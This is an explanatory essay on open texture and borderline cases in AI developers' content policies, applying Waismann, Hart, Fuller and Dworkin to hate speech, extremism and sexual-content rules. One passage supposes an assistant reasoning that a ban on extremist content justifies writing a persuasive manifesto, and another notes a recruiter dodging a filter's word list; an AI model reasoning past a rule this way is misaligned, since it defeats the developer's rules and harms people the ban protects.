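# Open texture and borderline cases in the prohibited categories of AI content policies

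## How a prohibited-category rule is written and applied

An AI content policy is a developer's written rules for what people may ask its system for and what the system may produce. It names categories of content that the developer forbids or restricts, commonly including hate speech, violent extremism and sexual content. A person or a piece of software must then decide whether a particular request or answer belongs to a category. The decision is often easy. A rule against violent extremism covers a request for recruiting material for an existing terrorist group, but not a request for the dates of a terrorist attack. In borderline cases, competent readers of the same rule can reasonably disagree. Legal philosophers trace some of these cases to open texture, the possibility that a case will arise that a general term's definition does not settle, however well the term is defined.

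### From the text of a rule to a label

A full rule has a definition, a list of what the category includes, an account of what it excludes, and examples. The *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, which describe what Google's assistant should not produce, have all four in short form. The rule on harassment and discrimination defines its category as outputs that incite violence, make malicious attacks, or amount to bullying or threats. It includes suggestions that a protected group is less than human or inferior, such as malicious comparisons to animals. The exclusion is looser and applies to every category on the page, with Google weighing educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses when it evaluates an output.

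Suppose a history teacher asks for a handout about a wartime poster, and the answer repeats the poster's comparison of an enemy nation to rats. Whoever applies the rule must first know whether the item being judged is the request, the answer, or the answer read together with the request. The answer alone compares a national group to animals, but the request shows that the comparison is part of a history lesson. They must then decide whether a comparison is still "malicious" when a teacher quotes it, and how much weight the educational use deserves.

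An annotator or a safety classifier may apply the rule. An annotator is a person who labels content according to a guideline, which gives detailed instructions for applying the policy, usually with definitions, exceptions and examples. A safety classifier (or guard model) is a model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, often with a category attached. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe their own classifier in *CoPE* and compare eleven other systems. Many of these have a fixed list of categories from training, so a developer who changes the policy must retrain the model. A few take the written policy as part of their input. Some return only a yes or no, while others add the violated category, a confidence score or a severity grade. Older classifiers learn from large numbers of human labels, so they also learn the annotators' reading of the rule, including any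 mistakes.

The assistant is the last kind of reader, since it must answer, refuse or do something in between. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it trains models toward this description and evaluates them against it. It also concedes that training can lag behind the text and that no training covers every situation that arises in real use.

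Developers can use the resulting labels to teach a classifier or an assistant what the rule prohibits and what it allows. The labels can also go into a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled test items on which developers and researchers score classifiers or models. In a running product, a label can block an answer. Yang and Crosier Samuel, in their account of a Harvard class on content policy, write that a classifier usually checks the model's output before the user sees it, and high-risk content, such as signs of an imminent attack, goes to a human reviewer. Human review happens in a tiny fraction of conversations.

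Action against an account requires more than a single flag. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a real-time block does not by itself indicate a violation, while a suspected violation may lead to a warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination. According to Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, including failed attempts to generate forbidden material. Google notifies users when it confirms a violation, repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the whole Google account, and users can appeal. For developers who build on Gemini, Google's *Abuse monitoring* page describes automated scans for content such as hate speech and sexually explicit material, followed by manual checks.

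The harm from a wrong label depends on how the label is used. In a filter, a wrong label denies one user one answer. In account enforcement, it can make a person lose access to the service, and in training data, it can change many later decisions without anyone noticing.

### The public wording in late 2026

OpenAI revised its *Usage policies* (2026) on 21 October, and the revision takes effect on 20 November. Anthropic's current text takes effect on 12 November, according to the *Anthropic API usage policy* page from ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The December 2024 text of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) was still in place on 21 October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page. The three companies divide prohibited uses into categories quite differently.

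| Category | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | No clause under that name; bans on "hate-based violence" and on threats, intimidation and harassment | Inciting, facilitating or promoting "hateful behavior"; discriminatory practices based on protected attributes | Content that facilitates "hatred or hate speech" |
| Violent extremism | Use of the services for "terrorism or violence" | Inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism or terrorism; "material support" for those associated with it | Content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism" |
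| Sexual content involving adults | Sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content; no clause on consensual erotica | Depicting or requesting sex acts; content on fetishes or fantasies; erotic chats | Content that facilitates sexually explicit content, for example content made for pornography or sexual gratification |

What a rule prohibits depends largely on its verb. To *promote* extremism is to take its side, so a text can describe an extremist at length without promoting extremism. A text can *facilitate* extremism without sympathizing with it, because facilitating depends on the text's effects. Whether a text *depicts* something depends only on its content. Anthropic's policy uses *promote* and *facilitate* for extremism and *depict* for sex, so read literally, it allows a novelist to portray a terrorist but not to write a sex scene. OpenAI's policy mostly lists activities that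 people may not use its services for, which leaves open whether writing about an activity counts as using the service for it.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not define "hate speech", "hateful behavior" or "violent extremism" in these public policies. Their exceptions also differ. Google reserves the right to make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, so a user cannot be sure of one in advance. OpenAI offers case-by-case exceptions to approved partners. Anthropic mentions fiction twice, stating that disclosed fiction does not break the rule on impersonation and that fiction does not excuse sexualising minors. Its clauses on extremism, hateful behaviour and adult sexual content leave open whether fiction is allowed.

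### The longer guidance behind a short clause

An annotator cannot work out what to do with the teacher's handout from a clause of four or five words, so large operations write longer instructions. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain why these instructions grow. A platform has to coordinate hundreds or thousands of people and wants them all to reach the same verdict on the same post. It therefore gives its frontline reviewers little discretion and has them follow what the paper calls "black and white codes", which leave as little as possible to personal judgment. Policy writers add a line to these codes for each new nuance they find, and instructions on when to pass an item up to a specialist team. That team can consider the rule's purpose, but it is slow and sees only a very small share of the cases. Yang and Crosier Samuel summarise a 2019 news report which found that Facebook's contract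 moderators were working from several sets of guidelines at once, including a 15,000-word document of "Known Questions".

AI developers publish some of this middle layer. Anthropic publishes lists of examples in help-centre articles such as *Using agents according to our Usage Policy*, which covers software agents that act on a user's behalf. Anthropic stresses in its *Usage policy update* that this guidance does not replace the policy. OpenAI's Model Spec contains short pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers, often to hard prompts near a decision boundary. OpenAI compares the arrangement to a constitution and its case law, since general principles cannot anticipate every case and need rulings to fill them in. It also acknowledges that the Spec does not record every internal policy distinction. Outsiders can therefore read the top layer and parts of the middle one, but have to infer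 the rest from what the systems do.

The layers of a company's policy do not always match. Google's general policy describes sexually explicit content by its purpose, with pornography and sexual gratification as examples. Its guidelines for the Gemini app go by what the output shows, and they list "erotic content" without reference to its purpose. OpenAI's rules for users differ from its rules for the assistant. The usage policy has no clause on consensual erotica, but *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the Spec includes erotica in the sensitive content that the assistant may produce only in appropriate contexts. The post also outlines rules against hateful content directed at protected groups and against contributing to violent extremist agendas, both fuller than anything in the usage policy. It describes an earlier version of the Spec, which OpenAI has since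 revised more than once, including on 18 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), and on 29 October, according to the aggregator page Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

A change in the public text is also weak evidence of a change in practice. When Google rewrote its policy, it announced in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the new language did not add policies or change their enforcement. A company could also change its internal guidance without changing the public clause.

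### How an AI policy differs from platform moderation

Much of this process comes from social media and suits chatbots imperfectly. Yang and Crosier Samuel place chatbots between Facebook, where people expect much moderation, and Google Docs, where they expect none because the document is private. A conversation with a chatbot also feels private, but the system helps write the text, and the user may share the result anywhere.

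A platform moderator reviews an item that already exists, with an author, an audience and often a caption or replies. Even with this context, readers can disagree. The Harvard class discussed a Facebook post that paired a picture of the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels with a quotation from him. Moderators had removed it under a rule against praising or supporting dangerous organisations, and users appealed, arguing that the post criticised false information. The students split almost evenly, leaning slightly toward leaving it up. Meta's Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews such cases, also decided that the post should stay up.

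When an assistant has received a request but not yet answered it, the developer has to decide whether the request itself is a violation. Anthropic treats requests for sex acts as violations, since its clause covers anyone who would "depict or request" them. An innocent question may also draw a hateful answer, and a moderator may have a legitimate reason to paste in a hateful post, such as asking for a translation. The Spec that thezvi outlined addressed the moderator's situation by allowing the assistant to transform sensitive material that the user supplied, though never sexual content involving minors.

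An AI system's developer also has choices that a platform lacks, because the system writes the content. The students proposed age limits, warning notes and the removal of advertising as alternatives to deleting the Goebbels post, but no moderator could have rewritten it. An assistant can tone a passage down, add context, or ask what the text is for before writing. However, the company is also more closely tied to the content, since any offending sentence came from its own product.

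Differences of purpose are the hardest to judge. OpenAI notes that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the text. A stated purpose helps somewhat, but a user can claim any purpose. Rules that depend on purpose, like Google's example of content created for sexual gratification, therefore require a fact that the system usually cannot check.

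### Three requests near the line

Yang and Crosier Samuel report that Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, told the Harvard class, "Wherever you draw the line you create edge cases." Three invented requests, one for each category, show where edge cases arise under the current wording.

Suppose a novelist wants a recruiting speech for the leader of an invented armed movement. Nobody can join the movement or send it money, so Anthropic's ban on "material support" hardly applies. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy forbade users to "depict support for" extremist organisations, which came much closer to covering a speech in a novel. The bans on promoting and facilitating extremism remain. A speech good enough for the novel might also persuade real readers if someone changed the names, even if the novelist's request was honest. Google's artistic exception could cover the request,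 if Google chose to apply it.

**Case B.** A user asks for jokes based on stereotypes about their own ethnic group. The public policies contain no rule for speakers who belong to the group, and an assistant could not verify their membership. Under Google's Gemini guidelines, much depends on whether a joke suggests that the group is inferior, and perhaps on whether it is malicious. OpenAI wants its models to generally go along with a user who asks to be roasted, even though a lower-ranking default discourages abuse. But a user who asks for a roast consents only to jokes about themselves, and jokes about an ethnic group are also about other people.

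**Case C.** A writer wants a brief, fairly explicit love scene between adults. Read literally, Anthropic's clause applies as soon as the writer makes the request, regardless of the scene's brevity or literary purpose. OpenAI's usage policy has no clause against it, so the answer would depend on what the Model Spec counts as an appropriate context. Under Google's general policy, the writer's purpose counts in favor of allowing the scene, while under the Gemini guidelines an annotator must decide whether "fairly explicit" is explicit enough and whether a love scene in a novel is "erotic content".

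## Open texture, vagueness and contested concepts in legal philosophy

The love scene in the last of those requests is doubtful because "explicit" is a matter of degree. The jokes are doubtful because people who agree about every word of a joke can still disagree about whether it demeans anyone. Philosophers of language and law have distinguished these kinds of doubt since the 1940s. Their distinctions matter for policy writing because a better definition removes some kinds of doubt but not others.

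### Waismann and the unforeseen case

The term "open texture" goes back to Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, an early twentieth-century group of philosophers who wanted to hold philosophy to scientific standards. The verification principle, which was central to their thinking, held that a statement has meaning only if some observation could show whether it is true. In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton (2023) recounts how Waismann attacked that principle in his 1945 symposium paper "Verifiability". Waismann called his idea *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts, and William Kneale, a fellow speaker, coined the English phrase.

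Waismann asked how one could verify that there is a cat next door. One can look at the animal, stroke it and hear it purr. But suppose it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. People would have to choose between calling it a cat with extraordinary properties and calling it a new species, and their past use of the word would not determine which to choose. He made the same point about gold, which a chemist of his day could define by the lines in its spectrum. A substance might pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new sort of radiation. Waismann conceded that such things do not happen, but argued that they might, and that the definition would then need changing.

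Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define open texture more formally in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P applies to *a*. The established use includes any attempt to stipulate what P means, so a careful definition does not remove open texture.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People already use vague words such as "heap" and "pink" in a fluctuating way. The ancient Greeks built a paradox on "heap", since taking one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap, yet taking grains one after another eventually leaves no heap. Waismann thought more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the cure with an agreement to call a man tall if he measures 1.835 metres or more. Whoever draws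 that line knows the doubt is about height, whereas with open texture nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will come from.

Open texture often appears when an assumption behind a word's use fails. Shapiro and Roberts take an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who observed that "mother" is not a vague word. People used it on the assumption that the woman who produces the egg, the woman who carries the child and the woman who rears it are normally the same person. Once medicine could separate the first two, the old usage did not settle who the real mother was. Speakers can respond by deciding the new case, by letting the word take on two senses, or by coining terms such as "gestational mother". Any of these may still leave unforeseen cases undecided.

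A content policy can rest on the same kind of assumption. Suppose a rule forbids reproducing a terrorist organisation's propaganda, and its writers assumed that such propaganda comes from the organisation itself. A model then writes a new text with the group's slogans, arguments and style, which no member of the group has seen. The writers can extend the rule to imitations, and probably should, but they would be making a new decision, because the old wording does not settle the question.

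Some concepts are not open-textured. Waismann spoke of the closed texture of mathematical concepts, which Thornton explains using a triangle. Once somebody has given the lengths of its sides and the size of its angles, no later discovery can make it doubtful that the figure is a triangle. Many philosophers would also exempt natural kinds such as gold, because they think the word refers to whatever underlying structure science finds. Shapiro and Roberts leave that question open, but find open texture intuitively right for man-made things such as cars and chairs. Neither exemption helps a policy writer much, because categories such as hate speech and erotica have neither mathematical definitions nor an underlying structure for science to discover.

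Ben-Yami objects that Waismann did not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The objection matters for chatbots because many of their hard cases are hard only for lack of facts. If an assistant cannot tell whether a user really teaches history, the doubt is about the user, and the category may be clear. One way to separate doubts about facts from doubts about meaning is to ask whether a reader who knew everything about the request and its consequences would still hesitate over the label.

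### No vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park, an example lawyers have argued over ever since. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less certain whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that general words must have some standard instance that nobody doubts, or people could not use them to communicate. Around this core of settled meaning lies a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Judges cannot settle these cases by deduction, because they can deduce what follows if a toy car is a vehicle but not whether to call it one.

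A judge who overlooks this commits the error that Hart's contemporaries called formalism. In one version Hart describes, the judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out some of its features (it normally runs on land, it can carry a person, it can propel itself) and treats them as the test in every context. That test would exclude a child's electric car from the park but admit bicycles and aeroplanes. A content filter can fail in the same way. If its test for dehumanising speech is whether a text compares a protected group to an animal, it will block the history teacher's handout and pass a text that calls for the group's expulsion without mentioning an animal.

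Hart allowed formalism one defence. When applying a criminal statute, a court may think it fairer to use the meaning that would first occur to an ordinary person, even if this sacrifices other values. Hart remarked that this is itself a social policy, though possibly a bad one. The defence has some force when a company suspends accounts, since users can only plan around the published clause as they would naturally read it.

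Hart was equally critical of the opposite error, made by some American scholars who were so absorbed in doubtful cases that they spoke as if rules settled nothing. He replied that even if there are borderlines, "there must first be lines".

### Why more rules do not finish the job

Hart returned to the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He begins it with two ways of teaching a standard of conduct. A father can take off his hat in church and tell his son to watch, or he can tell him that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. The example leaves the boy unsure whether he must use the same hand, do it slowly or put the hat under the seat. The spoken rule removes this uncertainty in plain cases. In doubtful cases, Hart argued, the words only mark out a standard example, and whoever applies the rule has to ask whether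 the new case resembles it "sufficiently" in "relevant" respects. For annotators, this means that the definition in a guideline and the sample items beneath it work in much the same way near the boundary, since both require them to compare cases.

Further rules about how to interpret a rule can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it. Lawyers have many such rules, called canons of interpretation. Hart argues that the canons are themselves general rules in general words, so they need interpreting too.

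A content policy can easily produce the same regress. A guideline forbids "malicious" comparisons of a protected group to animals, and annotators disagree about the teacher's handout. The policy writer settles that case by adding that quoting a comparison to teach about it is not malicious. Then someone requests a lesson plan built around the same poster for a private school whose founders agree with it, and the annotators disagree about what counts as teaching. A further rule could require teaching to include critical commentary, but someone would then have to decide how much is enough and whether one sentence at the bottom of the page is sufficient.

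Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, connects this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that any course of action can be made to accord with a rule under some interpretation of it. On Li's reading, a community's continuing practice fixes what the rule means in a new case. This fits well with Hart's account of plain cases as the familiar ones, in which people generally agree that the word applies and their agreement does not rest on a further rule. A company that recruits annotators from several countries cannot assume they share such a practice and may have to create one through training.

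The regress argument shows that no set of rules removes every doubt, though people sometimes take it to prove more. Even a tenth clarification may still be useful, and a guideline that cuts the share of doubtful items from 20% to 2% is a large improvement. How much clarification actually reduces doubt has to be measured.

### Deciding in the dark

Hart thought that a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance would be undesirable, even if one could be written. He argued that rule-makers cannot know every combination of facts the future will bring, and that their aims are therefore partly unsettled. Whoever banned vehicles from the park had decided that peace and quiet were worth excluding cars and buses, but had not considered whether they were worth disappointing children with electric toy cars. When that question comes up, they can weigh the two interests and make the rule's aim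 more definite. If they fix the meaning of "vehicle" beforehand, they settle the question "in the dark", as Hart put it, before they have weighed those interests.

In Hart's account, every legal system therefore compromises between two needs. People need rules they can safely apply to themselves without asking an official, but they also need some issues left open until a concrete case shows what is at stake. The right balance depends on the subject. A firm rule against killing works because few circumstances change how people judge a killing, and those few, such as self-defence, are easy to describe. Due care, by contrast, varies so much between situations that the law uses a standard of reasonableness and leaves courts to decide what it requires.

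Prohibited categories differ in the same way. The ban on sexual content involving minors resembles the rule against killing, since Anthropic's policy and the Model Spec that thezvi outlined both rule out exceptions for it that they allow elsewhere. Few people think further circumstances would change the verdict. Insults to a group are closer to the law of carelessness, since the speaker, the audience and the occasion can all change what a reasonable person would conclude. On Hart's reasoning, a developer that writes both rules equally rigidly will get at least one of them wrong.

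### Did Hart mean what Waismann meant?

Hart credited Waismann with the phrase "open texture" but seems to have used it for something else. Bix (1991) points out in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Waismann was concerned with extreme and mostly imaginary cases, such as a cat that returns from the dead, while Hart was concerned with everyday ones, such as whether roller skates count as vehicles. Hart also wrote of a "fringe of vagueness or 'open texture'" as if the two were the same, although Waismann had carefully distinguished them. Bix reads Hart's case for judicial discretion as mainly a policy argument that officials should apply rules in a way that leaves room for judgment, and denies that it rests on the nature of language.

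Hart's text supports Bix well, since Hart says that a fully closed rule would be undesirable quite apart from how language works. But Hart also makes the plainly linguistic argument about canons of interpretation, so his case does not rest on policy alone. Thornton finds the later literature split. Some scholars hold that law is open-textured only because its words are. Others, including Frederick Schauer, attribute the openness to rules themselves. Schauer argued that even a precisely worded rule that fits its justification now may later cease to fit it. Hart did not resolve the matter. He told Bix in a 1991 letter that open texture is a feature of language, but in his book he stresses the open texture of legal rules. Thornton partly blames the translation, which dropped the words "of concepts" and left a metaphor that writers could apply to almost anything.

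The disagreement matters in practice. In Waismann's cases, the rule-makers may know what they want but meet a situation they did not anticipate when they worded the rule, whereas in Hart's cases they may not yet know what they want. For example, a company might ban erotica because children use its product and because obscene output would embarrass it. When it introduces reliable age checks, the first reason no longer applies to adults, but the second still does. The company must then decide how much weight to give the second reason, which it cannot do by defining "erotica".

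### Five sources of doubt

A rule can be unclear because of vagueness, ambiguity, generality, open texture or essential contestability. These call for different treatment, though policy debates tend to label them all "vagueness".

| Feature of the term | What it means | Content-policy example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The words have two or more distinct meanings | A ban on content that would "depict support for" an extremist group could cover any portrayal of a supporter, or only a text that itself voices support |
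| Generality | One term covers many different things | "Comparisons to animals" covers rats, pigs and snakes alike |
| Vagueness | The term applies by degree and has no sharp boundary | "Explicit", applied to a love scene |
| Open texture | A case can arise that the definition does not settle | A model's imitation of a terrorist organisation's propaganda |
| Essential contestability | The proper use of an evaluative term is itself part of a moral or political dispute | "Hateful", applied to a fierce attack on a religion's teaching about women |

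Generality belongs in the table because people often mistake it for a defect. A rule against all images of real people would be very general but clear in its application to most pictures. Hart noted that law could not exist without general terms, since no authority can give each person a separate instruction for each occasion. A critic who calls a content rule "too broad" may be objecting to what it forbids, and a sharper definition would not resolve that objection.

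Ambiguity is the easiest problem to fix, because the writer usually knows which meaning was intended and can say so. Fixing vagueness requires deciding where to draw a line. An editor could shorten the novelist's love scene one word at a time, and no single deletion would make an explicit scene inexplicit. A policy can still impose a cut-off, such as a list of acts or body parts that a scene may not describe. This produces agreement, but two scenes that differ by a phrase can then receive opposite verdicts, and a writer who knows the list can evade it.

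The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept in 1956. Li describes the correct application of such concepts as "permanently and legitimately disputed", and gives justice, democracy, fairness and art as examples. Two annotators can read the attack on a religion's teaching in the same way, agree on who wrote it and who will see it, and still disagree about whether it is hateful. One thinks that respect for believers requires restraint, while the other thinks that respect for women requires plain speaking. Li borrows the organisational theorist Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where people lack information and more of it helps, and equivocality, where they interpret the information they have in conflicting ways and more of it may change nothing.

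Li goes on to argue that tasks of this kind will resist reliable automation however good the models become, because AI needs working definitions and contested concepts are hard to define in that way. That is too strong. A developer can always choose one version of "hateful", write it down and train a classifier, which may apply it very consistently. But the developer cannot present that version as neutral, because choosing it meant taking a side. It is also hard to show that a dispute over a word is permanent, since some that look endless stop when one side wins or both lose interest. Still, the prospect of agreement decades from now is of little help to a company that must label an item this week.

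Real items often combine several of these features. A joke about the user's own ethnic group is a case of vagueness because it can be more or less cruel, but people also disagree in principle about whether belonging to the group entitles the user to make it. Annotators who agree on how cruel the joke is still have to resolve that disagreement.

### Fuller's truck

The Harvard law professor Lon Fuller thought Hart was wrong about the easy cases as well as the hard ones. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asks what Hart would make of local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. Other citizens call it an eyesore and invoke the rule against vehicles. If cars and trucks are the standard instances of "vehicle", the memorial falls within the word's core meaning, and the rule forbids it. Yet few people would think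 the rule was aimed at war memorials.

Fuller thinks plain cases are plain because everyone can see what the rule is for. A council that bans vehicles from a park might want to keep it quiet or to protect people walking there. A noisy car conflicts with both aims, so nobody needs to ask which one the council had in mind, and applying the rule feels automatic. His second example is a statute that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police bring in two men. One was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning and was sitting upright, snoring. The other had settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Although only the first man slept, Fuller thinks a judge could release him, fine the second and still be faithful to the law.

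Both examples have counterparts in content moderation. The teacher's handout resembles the truck on a pedestal because it contains everything that the rule against dehumanising comparisons lists, but uses it to remember a wrong. The man with the pillow resembles a user who asks for a pamphlet to recruit young men into an armed group and deliberately avoids every word on the filter's list. A reader who considers only the words will block the handout and allow the pamphlet.

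Fuller also complained that Hart treated judging as cataloguing, like a library clerk deciding where to shelve a book. A judge has to do something about the case after labelling it. The complaint applies fairly well to annotation, where a person often chooses a label without knowing whether it will block one answer, count toward a suspension or help train the next model.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller took Hart to rest the core on the ordinary meaning of individual words. The truck is a strong example against that view. It is weaker against the view in *The Concept of Law*, where, as Bix reads it, interpretation starts from the situation the rule was aimed at, which in the park's case is ordinary motor traffic. A defender of Hart can also say that the truck troubles us precisely because it is a vehicle. The word applies, but the result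 is silly, so somebody must decide whether to follow the word or make an exception. This description separates the question of what the rule covers from the question of whether to apply it, while Fuller's combines them. The separation is useful to a company that wants to know whether its annotators misread the policy or disagreed with it.

A rule's purpose also has a penumbra. A silent electric car is acceptable if the council wanted quiet, but not if it wanted to protect pedestrians, so two readers equally faithful to the rule's purpose may disagree about what that purpose was. Fuller knew that purposive reading could go badly wrong. He imagined a judge who reasons that a statute against selling absinthe exists to promote health, that absinthe is healthy, and that the law therefore requires everyone to sell it. An assistant could similarly argue that a ban on extremist content exists to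 reduce extremism, that exposure to a persuasive manifesto builds resistance, and that it should therefore write one. Fuller's safeguard against such reasoning was that the structure of a rule and of the rules around it limits how far a judge may go in pursuing an aim, though he admitted that this structure also has doubtful edges.

### Dworkin and the undiscovered right answer

Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's view that a judge in the penumbra must choose between open alternatives, even if the choice is neither arbitrary nor irrational. He argued that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that when the rules run out, a judge must still look for the decision that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. On this view, a hard case can have a right answer even though able lawyers disagree about what it is. *Controversial Propositions of Law and the Positivist Embarrassment* describes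 judicial discretion as "infinitely more circumscribed" on Dworkin's theory than on Hart's.

Shiner goes further, arguing that Hart was his own worst enemy because his metaphors for judicial rule-making opened the way to Dworkin's critique. In 1958, before Dworkin came to his position, Hart had considered a similar one, that the social aims guiding a judge are already latent in the rule and the judge only draws them out. Hart declined to talk that way. He thought it simpler to say that laws are incomplete and that judges should fill the gaps rationally. He also feared that talking as if the aims were latent in the rule would make every legal question look doubtful.

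In content policy, a right answer that nobody can demonstrate does not produce agreement. Even if the best interpretation of everything the developer has published fixes a correct verdict on the jokes, two careful annotators may each try to work out that interpretation, reach opposite verdicts and find no mistake in the other's reasoning. Dworkin's theory allows for this, since he never claimed that the right answer would be obvious or provable. A case may therefore be borderline whether or not one of the annotators is right.

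Dworkin's argument is also harder to apply to a company's policy than to a legal system. A judge looking for the best justification of the law can draw on statutes, precedents and centuries of argument, while an annotator has a few pages of guidelines, perhaps some worked examples, and a public policy that the company may revise next month. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution with case law, which suggests that such material could accumulate. The more past decisions there are, the more grounds they can provide for favoring one new decision over another. Even without a full theory of right answers, Dworkin gives a reason to ask annotators for an argument as well as a vote in doubtful cases.

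Dworkin's and Hart's theories differ over what a label is. If Dworkin is right, the label on a benchmark item is a claim that may be true or false, so when two annotators disagree, at least one of them is mistaken. If Hart is right, an item in the penumbra has no correct label until somebody with the authority to decide chooses one, and the label records that decision. A majority vote among annotators is not enough on either account, because the majority may be wrong in Dworkin's view and, in Hart's, has no power to make policy unless the developer has given it that power.

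## Hate speech: evaluative words and missing context

Hart and Dworkin disagree about whether a label records a fact or a decision, and the disagreement is hardest to avoid when a rule uses evaluative words. Hate speech rules contain many of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not define hate speech in their public policies, but social media companies have written long definitions. Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers direct attacks on people, rather than on concepts or institutions, based on protected characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Many other definitions also combine an attack, a person or group as its target, and a protected characteristic as the reason.

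Facebook's hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to about 1,600 at the end of 2024 (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026, *Bending the Rules*). The new text breaks broad terms into narrower ones and adds definitions, examples and exceptions, but each of these still leaves some cases open.

### What counts as an attack

Meta sorts attacks into two tiers. Tier 1, the more severe, includes dehumanising comparisons, allegations of violent or sexual crime, slurs and harmful stereotypes. Tier 2 includes insults, calls for exclusion and targeted swearing.

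Even a plain insult can be hard to classify, because the policy's opening rationale refers to "serious insults" without saying how to tell a serious one from a mild one. To judge stereotypes, annotators need to know some history. Meta defines harmful stereotypes as dehumanising comparisons that people have used to attack, intimidate or exclude particular groups, often with links to violence offline, and lists the claim that Jewish people control the media as an example. For an unlisted stereotype, such as the claim that a minority's shopkeepers are greedy, annotators have to work out whether it has been used this way.

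Tier 1 exempts content about less than half of a group, so a user may write that some members of a nationality are murderers but not that most of them are. But people usually generalise without giving a number, as in "they are murderers", so the annotator has to decide how many are meant.

A statistical claim may contain no hostile words. Meta prohibits "unsupported comparisons" between protected groups' inherent intellectual capacity. Because the clause covers only unsupported comparisons, an annotator must assess the evidence, which a short post rarely includes. Meta treats Holocaust denial, which is also a factual claim, as an attack in itself. According to Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies* (2026), Meta's director of content policy, Ben Good, said the company removes denial because it is antisemitic and not because it is false.

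### Who is protected, and from what

Meta's list of protected characteristics is closed, but it protects some groups only partly. Age counts only in combination with another characteristic, and occupation gets some protection on the same condition. Refugees and migrants are protected only from Tier 1 attacks. This partial protection can still decide a case. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to take down a deepfake of a local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, that Meta had left the video up.

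Other definitions leave the list open. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) quotes a UNESCO definition that lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, then adds any "other identity factor". That phrase could cover disability, and perhaps social class or support for a football club.

Users can also attack a group without naming it. Meta treats some words as proxies for a protected characteristic, depending on "local nuance". In a post, "people from the north side" may mean a neighbourhood's residents in general or the ethnic minority living there, and someone from another city may not notice the second meaning.

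The distinction between people and ideas also depends on context. A user may call a religion a disease but may not call its followers one. However, Meta also prohibits attacks on beliefs and institutions when they are likely to contribute to imminent harm, intimidation or discrimination against the people associated with them. To judge that likelihood, Meta considers whether an election or conflict has raised tensions, whether the group has recently suffered violence, and sometimes whether the speaker is a public figure. Moderators can't determine these things from the wording of a post, and whether the same sentence about a religion is allowed can change from one month to the next.

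### Quotation and reclaimed slurs

People also repeat hateful words to report or condemn them, and members of a targeted group may adopt a slur as their own. Meta allows these uses, including "self-referential" and "empowering" ones, if the speaker's intention is clear, but may remove the content if it is not. A separate exception covers satire that mocks the hateful view.

The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) shows how unevenly reviewers can apply such exceptions. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arab culture posted a series of pictures, each showing a word that people use to demean men they consider effeminate. The caption, in Arabic and English, said that the user did not condone the words and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms". Users reported the post as nudity and as sexual solicitation. Five moderators, all fluent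 in Arabic, reviewed it. The first took no action, the second removed the post as hate speech, and the third restored it on appeal. After another report, the fourth removed it again and the fifth upheld the removal.

Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and sent it to an internal team, which found no violation. The Board agreed and called the removal a clear error, since the caption and its context placed the post "unambiguously" within the exceptions. On this view the case was never borderline, even though three of five reviewers got it wrong. A split among reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a case is borderline, since some of them may just have missed something. Meta could not explain the errors because it does not ask moderators to record their reasons, although it did say that the removals were based on the pictures of two particular words.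 The Board suspected that the problem lay in the guidance, which Meta supplied in English, and recommended translating it into the moderators' dialects of Arabic.

The use of a reclaimed word can be a borderline case even when nobody has made a mistake. People the Board consulted warned that some listeners may still hear a slur, whatever the speaker intends. Boicel gives the example of The Slants, an Asian American rock band that won the right to register its name, a slur, as a trademark. Many Asian American organisations disagreed with the ruling. A rule that defers to the targeted community therefore needs a way to decide who speaks for that community.

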